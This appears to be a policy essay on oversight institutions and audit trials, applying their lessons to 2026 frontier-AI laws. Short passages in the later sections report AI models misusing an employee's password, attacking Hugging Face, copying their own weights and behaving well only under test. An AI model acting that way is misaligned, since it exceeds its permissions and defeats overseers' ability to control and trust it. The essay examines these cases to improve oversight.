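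The arrangement was useful to industry too. In 1980 the Swiss-based company Biogen planned a plant in Cambridge. The Crimson's *Hospitality Cambridge Style* (1980) reported that Biogen chose the city partly because it had already argued about DNA and settled on rules. Two weeks after Biogen's announcement, the council recalled the review board to consider manufacturing, which the 1977 rules had not been written to cover.

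A later ordinance, the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), requires anyone using the technique to hold an annual permit and accept inspections. Permit holders pay for the committee's staff and consultants. If NIH abolishes its guidelines, the ordinance keeps the last version in force in Cambridge.

### Britain's fertility authority

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm outside the body, was born in England in 1978. The government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should allow. Parliament adopted much of the committee's advice in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began licensing clinics the following year.

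It is a crime to create a human embryo outside the body, or to do research on one, without a licence. The HFEA inspects clinics and laboratories and can refuse, suspend or revoke their licences. Parliament kept some of the largest questions for itself, including how long an embryo may be kept in the laboratory, which it limited to 14 days. When scientists wanted to use a third person's mitochondria (structures that supply a cell with energy) to prevent inherited disease, the HFEA consulted the public and reviewed the evidence, but Parliament voted in 2015 on whether to allow it.

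The 1990 act also set rules for who runs the licensing authority. The chair and deputy chair cannot be doctors, or people who have worked with embryos or funded research on them. At least a third of the other members must have such a background, but fewer than half may, so lay members always have a majority. Specialists can explain what a procedure involves, but they cannot outvote the lay members on whether to license it.

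In 2010 a new government proposed abolishing the HFEA and giving its work to other regulators, but it dropped the plan in 2013 after a consultation. Licence fees paid most of the HFEA's costs, so closing it would have saved taxpayers little, and another body would still have had to issue the licences.

### Why two of them lasted

| Body | Power or voice? | Before or after commitments? | Who paid? | Outcome |
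|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, United States | Voice, with a right to government information | Meant to be early, but some reports came after the vote | Congress, year by year | Closed in 1995 |
| Danish Board of Technology | Voice | Varied, since it chose its own topics | Parliament, year by year | Lost its legal status in 2012; now a foundation |
| GM Nation?, Britain | Voice | Before commercial planting, but also before the main evidence | Government, one fixed budget | Ended as planned in 2003 |
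| Cambridge, Massachusetts | The review board had a voice; the permanent committee shares in granting permits | After Harvard had planned its laboratory, but before work there began | The city at first, later permit holders | Permanent committee |
| HFEA, Britain | Power to license and inspect | Years after the first IVF birth, but before each new licence | Mostly licence holders | Still operating |

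OTA and the Danish board both lost their funding despite large bodies of work and admirers abroad. Their budgets were tiny for a national government, which may have made them easier to cut, since few voters would notice. Support from several parties didn't protect them either. OTA's board was evenly split between the parties, and in Denmark all the parties agreed to close the board.

A founding law did not protect an oversight body by itself. Congress stopped funding the OTA without repealing the law that created it. Cambridge and the HFEA were backed by laws that forbid laboratories to work without permission. If a government stops funding an adviser, it loses some reports, but if it closes a licensing body, laboratories cannot legally start new work until someone replaces it. The laboratories therefore have a reason to want the licensing body to survive.

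Five cases can't show whether the licensing power or the fees mattered more, because the two bodies that survived had both. Fees also carry a risk of capture, but the risk is smaller when they are compulsory and the company can't choose another overseer, as with the US nuclear inspectorate. An AI advisory panel with no role in licensing and no income of its own would be more like OTA than like the two survivors, however good its reports were.

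By the time Cambridge acted, Harvard had a specific laboratory to discuss, but the moratorium kept the risky experiments from starting while the board worked. GM Nation? needed no moratorium because the government had not yet approved commercial planting, but ministers set the deadline without waiting for the evidence. A panel on AI would need someone with the power to delay the decision it was examining until it had finished. Otherwise, the developer could easily train and release the model before a four-month inquiry ended.

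### Can lay people judge technical risk?

Many scientists in 1976 thought that people without training should not judge their experiments. Sidney Udenfriend, who directed a research institute for the drug company Roche and sat on NIH's advisory committee, feared "brush fires" if communities got involved (quoted in Park and Thacher). The worry is reasonable, because a layperson can't easily tell a sound argument about bacterial survival from a bad one and may trust whoever speaks best.

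The Cambridge board dealt with this partly by borrowing its extra safeguards from other groups that had studied the research, according to its chair, Daniel Hayes. The rule on weakened bacteria, for instance, started with a proposal at the University of Michigan. The members had to compare the experts' proposals and decide how much caution to demand where the evidence was thin, which is partly a question of values. Sheldon Krimsky, a board member, wrote afterwards that scientists' assurances often rested on analogy and theory, with little hard data. He was defending his own work, but scientists on both sides also praised it. According to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, the biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, admired the board's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed, though he thought the rule on bacteria was stricter than P3 work needed.

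Meselson was probably right about that. Many scientists later decided that the early fears were exaggerated, and NIH relaxed its guidelines. But the scientists who called for the 1974 halt had been cautious too, and the board's additions didn't stop the research. Lay and expert reviewers also missed the same risk. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked in the field at the time, says that people talked almost entirely about accidents and ignored the possibility that someone might deliberately make something dangerous.

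GM Nation? is weak evidence either way. Its volunteers were unrepresentative and lacked the main technical findings, so their answers show little about what a balanced panel could do with good information. The HFEA is a better test of whether lay members can work with specialists over decades, but it doesn't show how lay members would judge without expert help, because specialists serve with them and inspectors report to them.

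Cambridge also had advantages that are hard to copy. Park and Thacher point out that the board could hear from local scientists who openly disagreed with Harvard and NIH, and that a different city manager might have chosen a less independent board. Park and Thacher wanted the inquiry to also cover who would profit from genetic engineering and what its long-term uses might be, but the board's task excluded those questions. The board's final report said these questions needed a much wider public discussion.

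A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI, like the one Landemore proposes, would find it harder to get competing expert advice than Cambridge did. Cambridge's dissenting scientists could judge the proposed experiments from published research and their own laboratory work, but few experts outside an AI developer can examine its unreleased models.

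## Experiments on inspection, auditing and citizen monitoring outside AI

Cambridge might have adopted similar rules in 1977 without its review board, and we can't know whether it would have. Researchers who study pollution, workplace safety, village roads, clinics and banks can partly avoid this problem by comparing places under some form of oversight with similar places without it, which show roughly what would have happened without the oversight.

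The places compared must be similar, though. Inspectors tend to visit factories where people have been hurt, so a simple comparison with other factories could suggest that inspections cause accidents. Comparing a factory with its own past can make inspections look more effective than they are, because the year after an unusually bad one will probably be better whatever the inspector does. According to AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), even studies that adjust statistically for such differences can be highly inaccurate.

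Random assignment solves this. If a lottery picks which factories an inspector visits, those factories should on average resemble the others in everything that might affect injuries, including things nobody measured. A later difference in injuries then comes from either the inspections or luck in the draw, and statisticians can calculate how often luck alone would produce a difference that large.

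When nobody can assign oversight by lottery, researchers can sometimes use an unrelated rule instead, such as a calendar that determines which official examines a bank. They call this a natural experiment. It requires the extra assumption that the rule affects the outcome only by changing the oversight.

### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial of a different system with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The trial covered 473 factories, mostly textile mills, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them under the new system and left 240 under the old one.

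The new system worked like this:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover proper measurements. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees, which was often less than honest measurements cost.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
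4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the trial, the engineers also checked some factories that were audited under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but the engineers found 59% of them above it. Auditors had also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit. The table gives the share of particle readings that fell between 75 and 100% of the limit.

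| | Auditors' reports | Engineers' checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the new system evidently still invented some readings, but far fewer. Across all pollutants, they were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met a limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and were more honest under the new one. This makes it unlikely that the new system had simply attracted better auditors.

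About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network, reports a 28% drop. The size of the drop is uncertain because a few factories under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme values shrank the effect by between a third and a half, though the researchers had reasons to think those readings were real.

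The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were less than 50% above the limit.

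The trial introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it wasn't randomly assigned. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the money and still misreport. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per factory. They also warn that over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors.

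The regulator approved a version of the system for wider use in 2012, and it took effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of this kind. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator can choose who audits whom.

### Do more inspections help?

California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but were not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers, as Levine (2012) told Congress. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales, though a sample this small could miss a slight loss.

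Extra inspections achieved much less in Gujarat. Alongside the audit trial, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) doubled how often the regulator inspected a random set of plants and made the extra visits random too. These plants complied only slightly more often. An earlier version of the paper reports that the regulator cited them for violations more than twice as often as other plants, but Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator was no more likely to catch extreme polluters.

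When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to pollute most up to ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that these visits cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. This simulated estimate is less certain than the experimental result. The regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most, so its choices could have been better.

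The results of the two trials are compatible. In Gujarat the regulator was already visiting the plants it suspected, so most of the extra visits went to less serious offenders, which it seldom punished severely. California may also have had more hazards that employers could fix cheaply after a single visit, but neither trial tested that.

Inspection can also change behaviour before the inspectors arrive. In 2003, 608 Indonesian villages were about to resurface dirt roads with government grants of about $8,800 each. Normally a village had a 4% chance of an audit. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) used a lottery to select 283 of the villages and told them before building began that government auditors would definitely come and read their findings aloud at a village meeting. When the roads were finished, a separate team of engineers dug samples out of them, checked local prices and asked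 workers what they had earned. Olken compared the resulting cost estimates with the villages' accounts.

About 28% of the money was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with about 19% in villages where an audit was certain. One statistical method gave a smaller reduction of about five percentage points, which could be due to chance. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and an extra audit during construction made no detectable difference, so the threat of an audit seems to explain most of the reduction.

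The lottery raised the chance of inspection in the deterrence formula from 0.04 to 1, but missing money fell by only about 30%. To explain this, Olken points to the formula's other two probabilities, detection and punishment. The auditors reported faults in 90% of villages, but most were problems such as badly kept ledgers and missing receipts, which did not prove a crime. The audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. Missing money in those villages fell to an estimated 6%, presumably because voters could punish the head for what the auditors revealed.

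Officials in audited villages also gave more of the paid jobs to relatives, a practice the auditors did not check. The officials may have wanted reliable workers, but Olken finds some evidence that they were replacing theft with nepotism.

### Citizens as monitors

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job. Officials had to account for the money at open meetings, but by custom few people came uninvited, and the village head normally chose whom to invite. A separate lottery gave some villages 300 or 500 extra invitations. Other villages got the extra invitations with anonymous comment forms attached, and an outsider summarised the answers at the meeting.

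The invitations brought about 15 more people to each meeting, a rise of roughly 40%, but missing money fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. They reduced the theft of wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on the theft of sand, rock and gravel, which made up most of the cost. Olken's explanation is that a worker who exposes stolen wages may get his own money back, while one who exposes stolen materials gains no more than his neighbours do from a thicker road.

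The comment forms reduced missing money by 5 to 9 percentage points when schools distributed them, but did not reduce it when neighbourhood heads did. The heads seem to have given them to people who already liked the project. The forms they handed out came back with better ratings, even though more money was missing in those villages.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's data and found that the invitations and forms had a large effect in villages without an audit and no effect in villages with one. Perhaps villagers saw no need to watch officials whom professionals were about to check. The researchers looked for this pattern in existing data, so a new trial is needed to confirm it. If they are right, combining a public panel with a professional inspectorate may achieve less than either would alone, or at least less than the sum of their separate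 effects.

*Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) tested citizen monitoring of 50 government clinics in Uganda. The programme gave residents information about their clinic and encouraged them to monitor its staff. After a year, people used clinics in the programme 16% more than those outside it, and child deaths were 1.7 percentage points lower, according to a summary of the 2007 working paper from the research service GSDRC. Staff also turned up more often, and a follow-up study found that the benefits lasted four years, according to VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?*.

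Those striking results led another team to try a similar programme on a larger scale. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, report a trial covering 376 health centres in 16 districts. The programme gave residents and staff information about local care and brought them together to write action plans. According to an earlier summary of the trial, treatment and patient satisfaction improved modestly. But Raffler and colleagues found no effect on child deaths or on how much people used the centres, and no sign that citizens had put more pressure on staff.

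The larger trial deserves more weight because chance affects results from 376 centres less than results from 50, but it does not prove the earlier result wrong. Raffler and colleagues stress that the effects of such programmes depend on people's initial health, which changes as a country develops. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Community Monitoring Improve Health Service Delivery in Uganda?* also mentions political constraints on grassroots organising. Whatever the reason for the different results, a government couldn't copy the programme ten years later and count on the same benefits.

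### Supervisors who use their judgement

Bank supervisors are not assigned at random, but the US Federal Reserve divides the country into districts, and supervisors give more time to the largest banks in each. A bank that is the largest in its district will therefore probably get more attention than a bank of the same size that ranks tenth in another district.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used records of supervisors' working hours to confirm that the largest banks in a supervisory district get more attention from supervisors. They then compared these banks with similar banks in other districts that ranked lower by size. The top-ranked banks had less risky loans and steadier results, and industry downturns hurt them less. They grew just as fast and were just as profitable.

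This is weaker evidence than a lottery, because a bank that dominates its region might be cautious for reasons unrelated to supervision, such as having less competition. But Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the New York Federal Reserve, describes studies that used other accidents of geography or law, including a bank's distance from its supervisors' office. Those studies also found that more closely supervised banks had steadier income. All these studies compare more supervision with less, so they don't show what would happen to a bank without any.

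Supervisors may disagree about the same bank. By law, state and federal examiners take turns with many American banks, so a bank can't choose the more lenient one. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) compared the ratings that the two kinds of examiner gave the same bank under the same rules. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reported that the study covered state-chartered banks with assets under $10 billion from 1996 to 2010.

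Federal examiners were consistently tougher than state examiners. In an early version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues put them at about twice as likely to lower a bank's rating. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits when federal examiners were in charge, so the difference affected their accounts as well as their ratings. Banks that state examiners had treated more leniently were more likely to get into severe trouble later. This suggests the leniency was a mistake, though the alternating examination schedule can't rule out other causes of the trouble.

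In the early version, Agarwal and colleagues suggested that capture by local industry explained some of the gap. By 2013, they instead attributed it to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that examiners were lenient with banks because they hoped to work there.

One lenient rating may also affect how closely supervisors watch a bank afterwards. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), which uses the same rotation to study the 2008 financial crisis, starts from the premise that banks identified early as troubled got more scrutiny throughout.

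### What carries over to AI

In these studies, somebody could later measure what had happened, for example by retesting a chimney or digging up a road. An AI overseer can do this for some facts, such as whether a developer kept its logs, ran the tests it described or reported a model's hacking score correctly, but nobody can measure afterwards how close a model came to escaping control.

A second measurement also catches dishonesty better than it catches errors both evaluators share. If two honest evaluators use the same flawed test, they will agree and both be wrong. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could fool them both.

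Planted faults could partly make up for this. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which whoever is in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A developer could, for example, train a hidden bad habit into a copy of a model and give it to an evaluator who hasn't been told. This would measure how well evaluators find problems people already know how to plant, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

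The finding most likely to hold for AI is that auditors report more honestly when the company they audit neither chooses nor pays them and someone checks their work. This finding depends on auditors' incentives, which would be much the same whether they were measuring factory emissions or testing a model. But the trial does not show that pooled funding works by itself, because the factories' auditors were also randomly assigned and had their work rechecked.

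Randomly assigning auditors would be harder with AI. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms worked for the factories. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and few qualified evaluators, who need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is costly. That would help, but it would also increase the risk of capture.

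It is much less certain that honest reports would make developers safer. In Gujarat, they changed behaviour mainly at factories the regulator was likely to threaten with closure. These factories each had less than about $2 million of capital, so losing power or water was a serious threat. A frontier developer could ignore an accurate report if the worst consequence were a modest fine. Olken's auditors had a similar problem, since they could prove little beyond poor paperwork. An AI auditor who checks only whether a company has the right safety documents might do no better.

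The effect sizes should not carry over to AI. A 9% fall in injuries is an average over many common accidents, so it is weak evidence about preventing a disaster that has never happened. Reducing theft by 30% is a good result for a road programme, but an overseer who prevented only 30% of AI catastrophes would have failed. AI also changes faster. A guard fitted to a dangerous machine may protect workers for years, while a fix to one model may not work on its successor a few months later.

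The Gujarat inspections suggest that an AI overseer should use its judgement about where to look. There are few enough frontier developers that it could watch them all, but it would still have to choose which of their many training runs, internal tools and logs to check. The pollution regulator had past inspections to guide it, and its information was still poor. A new AI overseer would know even less, so it should pick some checks at random to find out what its judgement misses.

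Those random checks could also provide the missing evidence on AI oversight. Five companies are too few for a trial, but they may have hundreds of internal projects between them. An overseer could randomly select some of the less dangerous projects for close review, then compare how often staff broke the rules in the reviewed and unreviewed projects. The overseer would have to keep news of the reviews from changing behaviour in the other teams. Olken had the same worry about neighbouring villages, so he assigned audits to whole subdistricts.

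Banks are probably the closest match to AI companies, because they are rich and complicated and their supervisors use a lot of discretion. The finding that closer supervision didn't slow growth is encouraging, but it's doubtful that the same would hold for AI. Bank supervisors have long records of which loans go bad, while AI supervisors would have to ask for delays with much less evidence, in a race where a few weeks may matter.

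If bank examiners give different ratings under identical rules, AI supervisors will probably disagree more, since they have fewer settled standards. An agency that wants its country to lead in AI would also have a reason to be lenient, as state bank examiners did when they worried about the local economy. If two bodies took turns examining the same developer, any difference in their ratings would at least be visible.

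Citizen monitoring looks least promising for what happens inside AI companies. Indonesian villagers did little about missing gravel even though they could walk along the road, and the public can't see an unreleased model at all. Monitoring may work better where people have their own evidence and something personal to gain, as when a chatbot has harmed a member of their family. Schemes that let staff report concerns could have the same problem as the comment forms. If managers decide who hears about the scheme, the reports may be reassuring only because staff with concerns were left out.

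In all these trials, the citizens' task was to catch wrongdoing or poor service. The trials did not test whether ordinary people can decide how much risk is acceptable, as the Cambridge review board had to.

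## Laws and official bodies: what they can demand, see and test

Audits in Gujarat cleaned up the worst factories partly because a regulator could cut off their electricity. American state laws on frontier AI rely mostly on published documents and modest fines. The European Union can go further by demanding access to a model and restricting its sale. Bills in Congress would let a US agency block dangerous models, but none has passed.

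| Status in December 2026 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Law, in force | California's SB 53; the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models |
| Law, with main duties still to start | New York's RAISE Act (January 2027); Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028); California's SB 813 (approved verifiers by 2028) |
| Proposed | The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills in Congress; Amodei's five principles; Britain's "Manchester Compact" |
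| Voluntary | The EU code of practice; the White House Accord on Super Intelligence; federal review of models before release |

### California's disclosure law

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must:

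- publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any important change within 30 days
- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses
- report critical safety incidents.

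"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does this by giving expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

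The third duty is the most useful for oversight, because it gives a government information about models that only the company can use. But the company writes the summaries itself. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, must restrict access to staff who need it, and the public can't obtain the summaries under the state's records law.

The law also leaves the quality of a safety framework to the developer. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, developers simply have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company complies if it follows a weak framework but breaks the law if it falls short of a demanding one, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep its promises vague.

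No one routinely checks whether the company kept its promises, either. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to another California State Assembly analysis, but the final law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties. The state can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top category.

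Tips from staff are therefore important. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who comes across a misused password during other work may not qualify.

California's 10²⁶ threshold may already be too high to cover some frontier models. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less computing power than this. If California counts the same way, those models fall outside the duties to publish risk summaries and report incidents, although the law encourages developers to report on them anyway. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether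 to change the definition, and the legislature would then have to pass any change.

SB 53's defenders see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes a dilemma in which acting early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence, so that lawmakers can write better rules later. The law addressed a gap in disclosure. Shortly before it took effect, CalMatters (2025) reported that only three of 13 AI companies studied by a Stanford group regularly produced incident reports, and that the group's transparency scores had fallen over the previous year.

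After a year, Singer and colleagues count the law's influence on New York and Illinois among its effects. They say California still needs stronger outside evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. Most of the "verify" half of the plan has therefore yet to be carried out. The field is also small. One of the report's 13 writers has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI.

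### New York, Illinois and licensed verifiers

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. A developer can therefore write one set of documents for both states.

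New York's main addition is a standing office inside the state's financial regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Large developers must register with it and send it quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk. The office can also make rules, such as requiring a follow-up after an incident, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *New York S 8828*. According to BillTrack50, fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and developers must pay towards the office's costs. People harmed by a violation can't sue under the act, so enforcement depends on the state.

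DIGIT is very new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the appointment of a deputy director, Marc Gilman, previously head of compliance at an AI security company, on 21 September. In 2014, by comparison, the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 supervisors to each of the largest US banks. New York's attorney general will also have her own team, which was announced on 17 November, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). Her office has publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development.

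Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Under SB 315, signed in July 2026, large developers must undergo one every year from 2028. According to Kalkar and colleagues, auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer, but the law names no public body to approve them. Developers will presumably choose their own. The law forbids some conflicts of interest but does not adopt the random assignment and rechecking that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. A yearly audit will also miss a lot if developers keep releasing models at the pace of late 2026.

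California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, directs a state agency to designate independent verification organisations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Connecticut went a little further in May with a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers to check AI systems against its own risk standards. A company that passes can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. These laws may produce qualified auditors before anyone is required to hire them. That order is reasonable because so few qualified auditors exist, provided the requirement eventually follows.

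The federal government could override some of these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Some developers also want a single national rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's blueprint from June 2026 that would copy the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and stop states from making their own. That would extend the current duties nationwide, but states could no longer strengthen them, for example when a computing threshold went out of date.

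### The European Union's power to test and restrict

The EU AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission much stronger powers than any American state has. Since August 2025, companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market have had to document them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

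The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. If it suspects a breach or a serious risk, it can:

1. demand documents and information from the developer
2. evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access through an API or even to the source code
3. require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in Europe
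4. fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. A fine that size would deter the company in the earlier example, which gains $50 million by skipping tests, even if its chance of being caught and fined were only one in ten.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how developers can meet the duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the law and has to show that it does in some other way. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

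The EU's powers are weakest over companies' internal use of their models. The act is mainly about products, and it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so the EU's considerable powers mostly apply after that. A recall from the European market would have done little about the agents that attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, and the Commission can't halt a training run in California. California's own law, SB 53, explicitly covers internal use but gives the state little power. An overseer with SB 53's coverage and the EU's powers could do far more than California or the EU can now.

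### Incident reports and what happens after release

Governments learn about most AI failures from the developer, so it matters a great deal which failures the developer has to report. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
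- the developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Nobody was hurt when the unreleased model used an employee's password for nine days, so only the last of these definitions could apply. The company would have to conclude that the model had deceived it and that the episode made a catastrophe materially more likely, and its lawyers could reasonably doubt both. Even if a thief copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the first definition would not require a report until somebody was hurt, which is too late for a law meant to give early warning.

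The deadlines vary:

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
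| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline in the code |
| What the public gets | Anonymised yearly summary, from January 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary, from January 2028 | No routine publication of individual reports |

New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter, but it starts only when the developer recognises the incident. OpenAI's engineers took about two months to understand the first signs of the Hugging Face attack, so the 72 hours might not have started until then. The EU code fits the incidents of 2026 better, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights, and gives developers five days to report them.

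All these schemes keep the individual reports confidential. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) criticises New York for exempting these reports from its public records law. Secrecy is useful because a report may describe a weakness that hackers could use, and companies may be franker in private. But it stops outsiders from telling whether a company reported an incident on time, or at all. California's yearly summary will leave out names, as NASA does with pilots' reports, but it will probably arrive too late to warn other developers.

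Officials can share more among themselves. California may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other agencies and the federal government. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential reports with other states. Like Mehta's proposed clearinghouse, this would help officials notice when two developers had the same problem.

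For now, the public learns of incidents mainly when companies choose to disclose them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Meta has joined Anthropic and OpenAI in disclosing incidents.

Monitoring after release is weaker still. Members of the public can report a critical incident in California, but the state must review only the reports that developers send. The definitions also exclude most everyday harm. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice to thousands of teenagers in separate conversations, the harm would not meet the threshold of more than 50 victims in a single incident. Even if the developer saw the conversations, neither law would require it to tell the safety office.

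Often the developer doesn't have the evidence either. Kalkar and colleagues point out that records of what happens in practice belong to the schools, banks and agencies that use the AI, and often nobody collects them. In their example, Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company for data about its automated system. The agency could not give the state's auditor credible and complete answers on time, which delayed later audits. If a government can't get data about its own software, it will have trouble monitoring a general-purpose model in thousands of private businesses. With open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own computers, even the developer can't see how people use them.

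### Bills and promises in Washington

The federal government has so far relied on cooperation. In June 2026, 17 months after revoking President Biden's order on AI, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the administration was rebuilding something it had hastily dismantled (O'Brien, 2026).

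On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its four layers of control, a developer should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess it, and have an independent board committee make sure that problems get fixed.

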